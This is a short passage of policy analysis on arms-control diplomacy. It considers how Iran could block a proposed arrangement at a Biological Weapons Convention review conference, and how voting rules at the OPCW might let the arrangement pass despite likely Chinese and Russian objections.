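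The same offer would do little for Iran, which is under American sanctions and would be unlikely to receive the tools. Iran could block the sentence at a BWC review conference even if every other country were satisfied. At the OPCW, the bargain would need the support of only two-thirds of the members voting, though China and Russia would probably object to holding the vote.
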